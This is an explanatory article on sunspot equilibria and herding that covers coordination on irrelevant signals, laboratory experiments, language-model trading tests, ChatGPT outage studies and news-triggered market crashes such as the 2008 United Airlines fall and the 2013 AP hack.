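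Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single outcome also survives in coordination games with any number of players and actions, as long as the errors are small enough. But which outcome survives may depend on exactly how the errors are distributed, so an analyst who does not know the distribution may be unable to predict the outcome.

Heinemann and Moradi show that sunspots can also return if agents merely believe that some others follow them blindly. Suppose each agent in the fund thinks that two of the other nine always leave after a storm headline and always stay otherwise, and expects the remaining seven to reason as it does. With a breaking point of five, the same calculation puts the probability of ruin at 62.5% after a storm headline, so the agent leaves, and at 37.5% on other days, so it stays. This happens even though the blind followers may not exist, but only for breaking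 points of five and six. If the breaking point is lower, all the agents leave on any day, and if it is higher, they all stay. In laboratory tests, about a third of Heinemann and Moradi's groups came to follow such signals.

### Do sunspots explain modern bank runs?

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) argues that sunspots are a poor explanation for real runs. The theory does not identify which event will trigger a run, when the run will happen or how it will spread. Supervisors can't measure a bank's exposure to sunspots or include them in a stress test, so economists tend to invoke them only after a crisis. Rajan and Ruaño also doubt that global games solve the problem, because the results depend on assumptions about who knows what, which are hard to check when news spreads through social media.

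One proposed simulation models the spread of withdrawals directly. It has three banks with 50 depositors each. Two represent Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, American banks that failed in 2023, and the third represents a safer regional bank. In each round, depositors see their bank's condition, the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round, and posts from their neighbours in a social network based on Twitter data. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then decides whether each depositor withdraws and may write a post for the depositor's neighbours. A simpler version replaces the language model with a formula.

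The researchers ran each of 245 combinations of settings 20 times, for 4,900 runs in all. They varied three channels between the banks: links between their depositors, the density of the social network, and the spillover of bad news about Silicon Valley Bank to the other banks.

| Channels switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| News spillover only | 1 of 20 |
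| Social network only | 1 of 20 |
| Links between banks only | 4 of 20 |
| Links and social network | 13 of 20 |
| All three | 17 of 20 |

Links and a social network together did far more damage than either alone. The increase from 13 failures to 17 is small enough to be chance. Rajan and Ruaño report a tipping point at a spillover setting of about 0.10, below which First Republic usually survives. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the bank failed in 13 of 20 runs with no spillover.

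The simulation does not show that sunspots are unnecessary. The researchers scripted the decline of Silicon Valley Bank, so the trigger was actual bad news, and the model does not explain how a run begins without any. They also told the language model that depositors were more likely to withdraw if many neighbours were worried, so part of the contagion was built in. The formula gave similar results, but it too includes a response to neighbours. The simulated depositors also write to one another, so they are a poor guide to agents that only read the same feed.

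Rajan and Ruaño accept that the theory of multiple equilibria explains why banks are fragile. That theory is compatible with contagion through a network, which can explain how depositors come to expect a run. Diamond and Dybvig explain why that expectation makes withdrawing sensible.

Sunspots are also less mysterious than the criticism implies. In Cass and Shell's model, people know the probability of sunspots and correctly foresee the prices that will follow, although Rajan and Ruaño describe sunspots as unexpected by definition. Some of what makes a signal dangerous can be measured too, such as how many agents read it and how many withdrawals would make it a mistake to leave money in the bank. Diamond concludes from this that a bank is safer if its depositors have no common source of information. The criticism still holds for prediction, because sunspot theory gives no way to identify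 the storm headline in advance among the hundreds of others published that day.

### What a headline or timestamp needs

In a situation like the fund or the bank, a headline or timestamp can act as a sunspot for AI agents only under these conditions:

1. It affects payoffs only through the agents' responses to it, or its direct effect is too small to justify those responses.
2. Each agent's best action depends on what the others do, strongly enough to allow more than one equilibrium. No guarantee or limit on withdrawals makes one action best regardless.
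3. Enough agents see the signal before they act, and each thinks it likely enough that the others have seen it (above about 35% in the fund).
4. The agents have matching expectations about which action follows the signal, and expect a different action without it.
5. Their private information is not precise enough, relative to what they all know, to leave a single equilibrium. Failing that, they believe that some others follow the signal blindly.
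6. They cannot defeat the signal by acting just before it. This mainly concerns timestamps, which everyone can foresee, in places where the first to act gains an advantage.

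## Do people and simple learning programs come to follow meaningless signals?

Sunspot theory shows that an equilibrium based on a meaningless signal can exist, but not that agents would reach it. They would first have to learn to use the signal, which is harder than learning to use real news because a signal such as a storm headline doesn't help predict withdrawals from a fund until other agents start responding to it.

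Michael Woodford showed in *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (1990) that agents who merely adjust their beliefs to past results can end up in a sunspot equilibrium. *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) explains when this happens under a simple learning rule. Each agent keeps a separate forecast for each possible announcement. After every period, it moves the forecast it just used partway towards the actual outcome.

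In the ten-agent fund, each agent would keep one estimate of how many others leave on storm days and another for ordinary days. Suppose it corrects half of its error each time, and leaving is the better choice when it expects at least four others to leave. If the storm-day estimate starts at five, all ten agents leave on the first storm day. Each sees nine others leave and raises its estimate to seven, then to eight after the next storm. If the estimate starts at three, everyone stays, and it falls to 1.5 and then 0.75. The headline therefore becomes a signal only if the storm-day estimate starts at four or more and the ordinary-day estimate starts below four. Learning can widen this initial difference but doesn't create it.

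Agents may also disagree about what the signal is. Patir (2019), in *Synchronization in Sunspot Models*, imagines one agent that measures sunspots at 8 AM and another that measures them a fixed time after sunrise. The two agents get different random series. In Patir's simulations, 800 agents forecast an economy's output from two public streams of random numbers, and each agent's interpretation of the streams drifts in its own direction. If the drifts are similar enough, the agents learn to respond to the noise together and output becomes volatile. With more disagreement, their beliefs synchronise for a while and then diverge, so volatile and calm periods alternate. Beyond a critical level of disagreement, the agents practically ignore the noise.

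In a simplified version of the model, fast learners can stay synchronised at higher levels of disagreement than slow learners can. AI agents could similarly disagree about clock times if some read "nine o'clock" as local time and others as the server's time.

### Training and wording

Economists have tested sunspots on people in laboratories, where they can generate a signal at random and tell everyone that it has no effect on payoffs. Marimon, Spear and Sunder ran the first such experiment in 1993. Their participants forecast prices in a simulated economy while a red or yellow square blinked on their screens. The squares alone had no effect. The researchers then added initial training periods in which they secretly changed the number of traders in step with the colours. This made prices rise and fall with the colours.

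After training, the number of traders stayed fixed but the squares kept blinking. Prices still fluctuated, though less than before, and Arifovic and colleagues note that the pattern tended to fade towards the end. Siebert and Yang (2017), in *Discoordination and Miscoordination Caused by Sunspots in the Laboratory*, conclude that sunspots influenced behaviour but the experiment never produced a sunspot equilibrium. The colours followed a regular cycle, so they resembled clock times more than news headlines. If large payments fell due at nine for several months, AI agents that learn from experience might similarly keep expecting withdrawals at nine after the payments stopped.

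Duffy and Fisher (2005) studied markets with two possible equilibrium prices, one better for some traders and one better for others. They trained their participants, then made random public announcements about the price. The announcements determined the outcome in every session where everyone submitted bids at once and traded at a single price, but in fewer than half of the sessions with continuous offers and trades. Traders in the continuous markets had much more information about one another, which may have distracted them from the announcements.

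The announcement's wording also had to relate in meaning to the choice that traders faced. By that standard, a headline about investors pulling out of funds would be a much better signal for the ten claimants than one about a storm, even if both were irrelevant to their fund.

### Who else sees the signal?

In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) gave participants no training. They divided 288 students in Berlin into groups of six. In each of 80 rounds, a computer randomly paired students within each group, and each student picked a whole number from 0 to 100. Each earned 200 points minus one-fiftieth of the square of the gap between the pair's numbers. Matching on any number therefore earned the same, but 50 was the safest choice because the partner's number could be at most 50 away. Most participants also saw random signals of 0 or 100, and knew that these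 did not affect payoffs.

| Signals shown | Groups that came to follow a signal | Average distance of choices from 50 | Pairs that matched (within 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8 | 92% |
| Private, the same for both partners 62.5% of the time | 0 of 6 | 2.5 | 85% |
| Private, the same for both partners 90.5% of the time | 2 of 6 | 17.3 | 65% |
| One public signal | 6 of 6 | 46.7 | 83% |
| One public and one private signal | 5 of 12 fully, 2 or 3 partly | 31.6 | 55% |

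With a single public signal, a typical group took about five rounds to settle on picking the number the signal showed. The signal's meaning was obvious because the signal and the choices were both numbers.

Following a private signal is never an equilibrium in this game. If a player's partner follows a signal that usually, but not always, matches the player's own, the player earns more by picking a number slightly closer to 50. The partner should then move closer too, and this continues until both pick 50. Two groups still followed their private signals when these matched 90.5% of the time. They lost very little by doing so, because a player whose partner followed the signal earned 181 points on average by also following it and 183 by choosing the best reply. When signals matched only 62.5% of the time, the averages were 125 and 153, and every group learned to ignore the signals.

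Fehr and colleagues got a similar result with a common signal that reached each participant only 90% of the time. Two of six groups came to follow it, although theory again predicts that nobody should. So AI agents that read slightly different versions of a feed, or sometimes miss an update, might still coordinate on it if they respond only to large differences in payoff.

Adding a private signal to a public one made coordination much harder. Some groups followed the public signal, a few settled on 25 and 75 instead of 0 and 100, and others never settled on anything. All six groups that saw two public signals learned to pick the average of the two, so the number of signals was not the problem. Private data from an agent's user might similarly make it harder for agents to coordinate on a shared headline, even if neither the data nor the headline is relevant to the decision.

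People can also learn to follow a colour without training. In *Believe it or Not* (Battiston and Harrison, 2023), 30 groups of four chose between a red asset and a blue one for 80 rounds. Each asset was worth between $0 and $5 to each person, plus $5 for every other group member who chose it. Before each round, an experimenter drew a ball from an urn, and every screen in the room turned red or blue to match. People chose the asset that matched the screen about half the time at first, as they would have by chance, and more than 90% of the time by the last rounds.

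After every 20 rounds, most groups saw a message showing what they would have earned if everyone had followed the colour. Battiston and Harrison estimate that this message caused more than a third of the increase, although it contained nothing that would help anyone predict later rounds. Publishing how well an arbitrary rule would have performed might have a similar effect on trading agents.

Seeing other people's choices did not make people more likely to follow the colour. In the first 20 rounds, people who saw how many in their group had chosen red were about 23 percentage points less likely to follow the colour than people who saw only one other member's choice. People who saw no one else's choices followed the colour about as often as those who saw one. This may be because choices are ambiguous, since someone who picks red on a red screen may be following the screen or may just have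 a valuable red asset that round.

### Will people follow a signal that makes them worse off?

Following the signal did not hurt the group in the number game or the two-asset game, but in the fund, every agent loses when all ten leave after a storm headline. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) found that people playing Chicken followed private recommendations only when doing so paid more than the game's Nash equilibria. This suggests that people would ignore a signal that harmed them, but other experiments have found that groups sometimes follow harmful signals.

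Arifovic and colleagues recruited 72 people for 12 sessions of 50 periods. The six people in each session acted as firms, which were more productive when the other firms employed more workers. If all firms hired many workers, each earned 8 per period, compared with about 3.1 if all hired few. An announcement in each period forecast either high or low employment. The researchers told participants that the announcements were random and that the experimenter knew no more than they did about what would happen. But in six practice periods, the researchers had arranged for employment to match the announcements.

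Groups largely followed the announcements in nine of the 12 sessions. A group that followed them perfectly would earn about 6 per period on average, a quarter less than if it always hired many workers. In half the sessions, the researchers paid participants for accurate forecasts instead of profits, so low employment cost them nothing. Five of these six groups followed the announcements, compared with four of the six paid for profits.

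The other three groups each drifted to a single outcome, low employment in two cases and high employment in one. High employment was worth choosing only if at least five of the six firms chose it, so two firms choosing low employment were enough to make that the better choice. In one session, only two or three participants responded to a long run of "high" announcements. They earned less than the others and gave up, and the whole group ended with low employment. A signal that points to the worse outcome may be easier to learn than one that points away from it, because the worse outcome needs fewer followers.

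The practice periods make it hard to tell how much of this came from the announcements. Siebert and Yang ran their experiment without practice periods, and had 87 students play 40 rounds in fixed groups of three. Option A paid €12 if all three chose it and nothing otherwise, while option B always paid €7, so a player should choose A only if the chance that both others will choose it is above 58%. In two versions of the experiment, a die thrown in front of everyone decided whether the screen announced that the majority would choose A or that it would choose B.

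| Announcements | Groups | Settled on A | Settled on B | Followed the die | Did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 0 | – | 1 |
| A and B equally likely | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B five times in six | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The four groups that followed the die could expect to average €7.83 per round, whereas always choosing A would have paid €12. The die affected choices from the first round, when the announcement was B. In that round, 76% of the players without announcements chose A, compared with 37% of those who saw a fair die and 53% of those whose die favoured B.

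There are few of these groups, and most differences between them are only weakly significant. When the die favoured B, average earnings over the whole experiment were €9.08, against €10.45 without announcements, a difference that could be due to chance. Siebert and Yang also ran one session in which the die favoured A, but they saw no effect and left that session out of their analysis.

People don't follow harmful signals in every game. In a 2012 experiment by Beugnot and colleagues, one option was both the most profitable and the safest. Random signals disrupted coordination on that option, but no group learned to follow them. In a simulated bank run, Arifovic and Jiang found that announcements mattered only when people were very unsure what others would do.

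Heinemann and Moradi made their signal harder to follow by charging people to read it. They had 176 people, in groups of eight, choose between a safe option that paid 33 points and a risky one that paid 58 if enough others chose it and 8 if not. Anyone could pay one point to read a message that recommended one of the two options at random. Every reader saw the same message, but nobody could see who else had read it.

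About 70% of the participants bought the message at least once, and they usually followed it. But the share of all decisions that followed a message fell from about 15% in the first rounds to 7.5% in the last. A third of the groups came to follow the message, but only when the number of people needed for success was in a middle range. Only two of the 22 groups kept this up throughout. On average, participants guessed that twice as many people would read the message as actually did. In the researchers' theory, this kind of mistaken belief makes sunspots possible again.

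People may also make the opposite error and ignore a beneficial signal when they don't know what others expect. Siebert and Yang attribute this conclusion to Cason and Sharma (2007), who had people play against robots whose simple decision rules the players knew.

### Programs in the minority game

The people in these experiments could understand what an announcement suggested. The minority game, which physicists use as a simplified model of a market, has much simpler players. In every round, an odd number of programs each choose one of two rooms, and those in the less crowded room win. This is an anti-coordination game, so a shared signal is useful only if it helps the programs spread out.

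Each program sees which room won in the last few rounds, written as a string such as 01 for the last two. It has a small set of fixed lookup tables, drawn at random at the start, that assign a room to every possible string. One table might choose room 1 after 00 or 11 and room 0 otherwise. After each round, every table that would have picked the winning room gains a point, whether or not the program used it. The program uses its highest-scoring table in the next round.

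If 101 programs chose at random, the number in a room would typically differ from an even split by about five. The imbalance is roughly the same with long strings, because there are so many possible tables that hardly any two programs share one. Strings of two allow only 16 tables, so if each program holds two, each table appears about 13 times and large groups of programs move together. For short strings, the typical imbalance grows in proportion to the number of programs, rather than to its square root as it would if they chose at random. At intermediate lengths, the programs split more evenly than they would by chance.

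The programs can coordinate without learning from the past, although researchers initially assumed that they were learning from it. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1998), Cavagna replaced the real history with a random string in every round and gave all 101 programs the same string to use as history. The imbalance between the rooms was the same as with the real history at every string length, including the lengths at which the programs did better than chance. When each program received its own random string, coordination disappeared and the results were the same as if all of them had chosen at random.

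The shared string works as an extrinsic signal. If many programs use tables that choose room 1 after 01, room 0 tends to win whenever 01 appears. Tables that choose room 0 after 01 then gain points, and more programs use them. With separate strings, a program's own string doesn't help predict where the others will go, so its tables' scores are noise.

The programs don't need to model one another or detect that they all see the same string. However, they could rarely ignore the signal, because only two of the 16 possible tables for strings of two give the same room for every string, and such tables are vanishingly rare for longer strings. Cavagna's result therefore shows that a shared signal doesn't need to be true or relevant to coordinate programs that already respond to it, but not that an AI agent with a thousand headlines to choose from would start responding to any one of them.

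Challet and Marsili later corrected the claim that real history never matters in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*. If one room wins more often after a particular string, some strings must appear more often than others in the real history, whereas random strings all appear equally often. When there are few possible strings relative to the number of programs, the programs' choices remove any bias, and random strings give the same results as real ones. When there are many possible strings, the bias remains, and the rooms are more evenly balanced with the real history than with random strings. The real history is also crucial in many variants of the game.

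Challet and Marsili's correction concerns how often each string appears, not whether it is true. They point out that random strings would give the right results again if they appeared with the same uneven frequencies as the real ones. But those frequencies depend on the programs' own behaviour, so nobody can know them before the game is played. Price data has the same problem, but news about distant storms does not.

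## Is herding on public data the same as coordinating on a signal?

Researchers and regulators often say that traders who act alike are herding. Strictly, herding means following the observed actions of others over one's own information. But people also use the word for agents that rely too heavily on public information, and for agents that all act on a signal with no relevant information, such as the storm headline in the ten-agent fund. Only the last is coordination on an extrinsic signal. An agent misled by the crowd will stop following it once it has better data, but one that expects the others to leave the fund will leave even if it knows the fund is sound.

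### Information cascades

In an information cascade, agents act one after another, and each sees what earlier agents did but not what they knew. Abhijit Banerjee described the effect in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and its price stays at 50. Each agent has a private report on the share that is right 70% of the time, and follows its own report if the evidence is evenly balanced. The first two agents get good reports and buy. The third gets a bad report, but can infer from the first two purchases that those agents had good ones. Its bad report cancels out one of the good reports, which leaves a 70% chance that the share is worth 100. The third agent therefore values the share at 70 and buys it for 50.

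The third agent would have bought regardless of its own report, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its purchase. The fourth agent and everyone after it are in the same position as the third. If the share is worthless, there is a 9% chance that the first two agents both get good reports and start a cascade of buying. Including cascades that start later, the crowd makes the wrong choice about 15.5% of the time, however many agents there are. If a hundred agents pooled their reports instead, the majority of reports would almost never be wrong.

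The cascade is easy to break because it is based on only two reports. Even after a thousand purchases, agents with bad private reports would stop buying if they saw a bad public report that was slightly more than 70% reliable.

A cascade also requires agents to act in sequence, so it is less likely among agents that all trade at nine o'clock. Those agents can still coordinate on a signal.

A price that responds fully to each trade also prevents cascades. It would rise to 84.5 after the first two purchases. The third agent, which values the share at 70, would then sell, so its decision would again depend on its own report. In a 1998 model by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky, herding can return if the price adjusts too slowly, which happens when the dealer who sets the price is less sure than the traders that there is any news to trade on.

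### Relying on public information

Agents may give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies because it helps them predict one another. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed this in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Each agent in their model wants its estimate to be close to the truth and also to the average of the others' estimates. Let *a* be the precision of the public signal, *b* the precision of each private signal, and *r* the strength of the motive to match the others, from 0 to just below 1. In equilibrium, each agent gives the public signal a weight of

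a / (a + b(1 − r))

and gives the rest to its private signal.

If both signals are equally precise (a = b = 1) and agents care only about the truth (r = 0), they give each signal half the weight. If *r* is 0.8 instead and the others still give the public signal half their weight, an agent does best to give it 0.7, because it helps predict their estimates as well as the truth. But if they all do this, the best weight rises to 0.78, then to 0.81, and settles at 0.83. If a news feed is 6 points too pessimistic, the average estimate will then be 5 points too low, compared with 3 points if nobody tried to match the others.

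If agents care at all about the truth, the formula gives a storm headline no weight, because the headline's precision is zero. If they care only about matching (r = 1), the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and any weight is possible. People in Fehr and colleagues' number game were in this position because they had no true value to estimate. Every group that saw a single public signal came to follow it.

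| | Information cascade | Overweighted public information | Coordination on an extrinsic signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents follow | Earlier agents' actions | A public signal about the true value | A signal unrelated to the true value |
| Does an agent's payoff depend on what others do? | No | Partly | Yes |
| Would an agent stop if it alone learned the true value? | Yes | Only partly (its weight on the public signal would fall from 0.83 to 0.67) | No |

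Agents may also rely on a feed simply because they have little other information. An agent whose private signal is a tenth as precise as the feed gives the feed 91% of the weight even if it isn't trying to match anyone. AI agents with the same default feeds could be in this position, and would then move together after every major news item because each was responding to the same information.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

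In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether language models herd in a market based on Avery and Zemsky's model. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. As in the cascade example, a share was worth 0 or 100 and each trader's private signal was right 70% of the time, but here the price adjusted after each trade. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon received the price and the past trades, then chose one action for a good signal and one for a bad signal. A model that chooses the same action for both is ignoring its own signal.

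| | Professionals, price adjusts fully | Models, price adjusts fully | Professionals, price adjusts slowly | Models, price adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Made the same trade and followed the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The figures are averages across four models, and the professionals' share in the last row is estimated from simulations. In an earlier draft of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested only three models and reported that they followed their own signals in 56–92% of decisions and made the same trade regardless of those signals in 0–5%.

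Hansen and Lee call it "rational" to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one, but this was not always the most profitable choice. When the price adjusted slowly, joining the crowd would have paid more in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did so. In one case, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the share at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it chose to sell on a bad signal. Had it accounted for the earlier trades, it would have valued the share at 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, and bought after either.

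The same omission explains why models sometimes traded against the crowd. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.5 after a run of sales. One model's valuation after a bad signal was 30, still above the price, although both the signal and the earlier sales suggested the share was worthless.

So the models avoided herding mainly by ignoring what the other traders had done. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, they followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. Trading firms couldn't give such precise instructions, because nobody outside a laboratory knows when herding is optimal. But they have good reason to train their agents to learn from other people's trades. In simulations, markets of the better-instructed models usually reached the right price faster, but in a few runs a cascade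 left the price far from the share's true value.

The experiment also gave each trader a separate signal, so traders who acted on their own information did not all make the same decision. If ten agents have independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If all ten get the same signal from one feed, that chance is 30%. Hansen and Lee similarly warn that traders who use AI to interpret news may receive more uniform signals.

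Agents that share a model can all make the same mistake even without herding. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's decisions hardly changed, so newer models may be less prone to this mistake.

Other tests suggest that models do follow opinions they read. In Fin-Bias, an experiment described by Ren and colleagues, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even when the rating was fake. Past prices can influence models too. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents in a simulated market expected recent price trends to continue and acted on those expectations much more consistently than human investors usually do.

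These findings may be compatible. Hansen and Lee's models had the exact reliability of their signals, so they could easily calculate a value, but they had only a list of trades from which to infer other traders' views. An analyst's rating or a rising price points much more directly to an action. If models follow whichever input points most clearly to an action, a feed full of ratings could prompt many agents to act at once. Ren and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether agents in live markets mostly copy such opinions or rely on their own information.

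Hansen and Lee's traders gained nothing by matching one another, so the experiment does not show whether language models would coordinate on a signal if they were rewarded for matching. All four models also date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Traders that read the same news

Programs were trading on news long before language models became common. In *First to "Read" the News* (2020), Bastian von Beschwitz, Donald Keim and Massimo Massa studied programs that used a service that scores news articles for automated trading. Some scores were inaccurate, which let the researchers separate the effect of the scores from that of the news itself. Scores made prices and trading volume respond faster to articles, and inaccurate ones caused small price distortions that the market quickly corrected.

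This is good evidence that programs can act together on a shared error. But the quick correction suggests they mistook the score for information, since other traders could profit by betting against them. In the fund, by contrast, an agent that stays when everyone else leaves gets nothing.

Human investors make similar mistakes with old news. In *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (2011), Paul Tetlock measured how closely each news story about a company resembled the previous ten. Share prices reacted less to repetitive stories, but the reactions tended to reverse over the following week, especially in shares that individual investors traded heavily. Tetlock attributes the reversals to these investors overreacting to old information. But a trader who knows that a story is old might still buy because others are likely to react to it, and prices alone do not distinguish this trader from one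 who mistakes the story for new.

More recent studies use ChatGPT outages to see what happens when many investors lose the same tool at once. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that outages reduced trading volume by roughly 10% of its average, according to Singapore Management University. The effect was stronger for companies with news just before or during the outage. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news, so at least some of the trading was probably a common response to that news.

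Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, looked for signs that ChatGPT makes individual investors trade alike. The study compares trading in 2,340 companies' shares during 21 ChatGPT outages, all in US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, with trading at the same times of day over the previous five trading days. During outages, individual investors made about 6% fewer trades and share prices moved less in step. The strongest common pattern across the market explained 11.4% of the variation in returns, compared with 17.0% when ChatGPT was working. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, more than twice the fall in volatility specific to individual companies.

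When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to keep falling for a few minutes after heavy selling by individual investors, then recover within days. Xiaoxue He interprets this pattern as a shared overreaction. The pattern was weaker for companies that had recently been in the news more, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers vary more when it has more material to draw on.

The study attributes this "GenAI-induced herding" to a shared tool, not to investors imitating one another, so it is closer to monoculture than to a cascade. The evidence that investors traded in the same direction is weaker than the evidence that prices moved together. Outages had no statistically significant effect on how one-sided investors' orders were, although the balance of orders fluctuated more. Most estimates linking outages to the price reversal are only weakly significant. Xiaoxue He had no access to investors' prompts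 or accounts, so it is unclear whether they received similar answers.

ChatGPT may also repeat opinions that are already common in the market. CUHK Business School quotes Professor Wu as saying that generative AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment" and has no independent influence on trading. Trading changed during ChatGPT outages, which is some evidence that the tool does have an influence. But the change doesn't show whether ChatGPT created a shared view or only spread an existing one to more people.

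*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) links investors' prompts to their trades on an American wealth-management platform. Investors who adopted the platform's AI assistant shifted 7.6 percentage points towards index funds and away from individual stocks. On average, this reduced the expected return they lost to poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points. Diversifying is sensible for such investors whatever others do, so the shift looks like a common response to sound advice. A shared tool can therefore lead many people to the same good decision, although *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha* (Alsahli, 2026) warns that people who rely on the same chatbot "will be wrong together" when its methods stop working.

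*AIDA* (2026) examines programs that profit from opportunities such as price gaps between cryptocurrency exchanges on public blockchains. During OpenAI outages, operators on one network, Base, deployed new trading code at 76% of the usual rate, but programs already running kept trading as normal. If the same language model wrote many of these programs, they could behave alike even while the model was offline, and a study that only compared trading during outages with trading at other times would miss that similarity.

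### How do researchers measure herding?

Researchers with data on individual traders often measure herding with a method that Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed in 1992. For each share, they find the gap between the proportion of its traders who bought and the average proportion across all shares, then subtract the gap expected if traders acted independently. If eight of the ten agents trading a share buy it, and the average across all shares is half, the gap is 30 percentage points. Independent trading would produce a gap of about 12 points on average, so the measure is about 18 points. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied this measure to AI agents trading in live markets.

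Researchers without such data can look for herding in prices. A method from Chang, Cheng and Khorana (2000) measures how far individual shares' returns lie from the market's return. This spread should grow in proportion to the size of the market's move. If it grows less than that during large moves, researchers infer that traders were following the market instead of judging each share separately.

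Studies often describe such patterns as imitation. For instance, *Testing for Herding in Artificial Intelligence–Themed Cryptocurrencies Following the Launch of ChatGPT* (Ballis and Anastasiou, 2023) concludes from daily market data that investors imitated one another when these currencies fell. But such data do not show what investors knew or whose trades they had seen.

Even data on every trader would not reveal the cause. The measure would be about 18 points whether the eight agents bought because of strong profits, a quirk of their shared model, a cascade or a storm headline. Hansen and Lee use the term "spurious herding" for cases in which many traders' private information happens to coincide, which could happen every day among AI agents with the same feeds.

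To separate these causes, researchers would need records of what each agent had read, which model it used and which earlier trades it could see. They would also need something that changed one of these factors but not the others, such as an outage that cuts off access to a model or an inaccurate news score that changes the content of a signal. To identify coordination, a study would have to change what agents expect the others to do, as in the test that pairs one agent with nine programs that always stay. None of these field studies could do this.

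## What do market crashes triggered by news and prices show?

Trading records rarely reveal why traders acted alike, but a few sudden market moves have a known trigger and a timeline accurate to the minute or better. In three of them, traders reacted to a false news report. A false report doesn't change what a share is worth, so it can move the price only through what traders believe about the report or about one another. In a fourth case, the flash crash of May 2010, there was no such report, and traders and their programs were reacting to the market's own prices and volumes. (A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours.)

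### Old news about United Airlines

In December 2002, the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. Almost six years later, a link to the story appeared among the most popular business articles on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. Cohen (2008), a manager at Google, writes in *Update on United Airlines story* that Google's news-gathering program found the link at 1:36 AM Eastern time on Sunday, September 7, 2008. The story had no date, but the page showed that day's date above it, so Google News indexed it as new.

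On Monday morning, an employee of a financial information company came across the story while searching for recent bankruptcies, and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for professional traders. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) reconstruct what followed in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*:

| Time (Eastern) | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary goes out | $11.85 |
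| 10:57 | A steep fall begins | – |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low, 76% below Friday's close | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | Bloomberg News runs its own headline | – |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports the airline's denial | Trading halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | The price is 11.2% below Friday's close | $10.92 |

Carvalho and colleagues describe a study by Lei and Li which found that investors traded more often and on more exchanges during the plunge, but not in larger amounts. Nasdaq let the trades stand, so anyone who had sold at $3 was stuck with the loss. In the main dispute afterwards, Tribune and Google blamed each other, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*.

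Traders who believed the story had good reason to sell regardless of what others did, because a bankruptcy can leave shares almost worthless. The fall therefore looks like traders reacting to the same false information. Four other large American airlines fell by 26–32% at the same time, which fits traders believing that United's troubles would spread to its rivals. A careful reader could have spotted the mistake, since the story mentioned a share price of 97 cents. Some traders may well have spotted it, because the price recovered more than half of its loss before Bloomberg reported the denial.

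The story had been online for about 33 hours without doing any harm, according to Columbia Journalism Review. But the stock market was closed for all but the last hour and a half of that time, and few investors may have seen the story on a newspaper's website. The delay therefore does not necessarily mean that the story worked only once traders knew that others had seen it, as a sunspot would. A trader who believed the story and was the only one to have read it would have had the most reason to sell, since the price was still near $12. By contrast, an agent that alone saw the storm headline would have had no reason to leave the ten-agent fund.

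Old news that is true can also move prices. Carvalho and colleagues cite the case of EntreMed, a biotechnology company whose share price reacted strongly to a front-page New York Times article about a scientific discovery. The journal Nature and a less prominent Times article had reported the same discovery more than five months earlier. Many investors had probably missed the first reports, but others could have bought because of the article's prominence rather than its content, expecting the front page to bring in more buyers.

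United's slow recovery is harder to explain. Carvalho and colleagues used the overall stock market, airline shares and the price of oil to estimate what United's share price would have been without the false story. The actual price was still well below this estimate after three trading sessions and caught up only on the seventh day. The researchers tested several explanations, including doubts about the quality of information on the airline, and found no evidence for any of them. Traders who knew the story was false might have coordinated by staying away because they expected others to do so, but the data contain no specific evidence of this. The estimate is rough, because the model behind it explains only about 40% of the variation in United's returns.

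### A hacked account and a misreported interview

At 1:07:50 PM on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. In Toronto, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 0.95% in just over two minutes (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016, *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*). *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* puts the index's loss at $136.5 billion. At 1:10:02 an Associated Press journalist wrote that hackers had taken over the account, and a White House correspondent confirmed this four seconds later. The market recovered about as fast as it had fallen.

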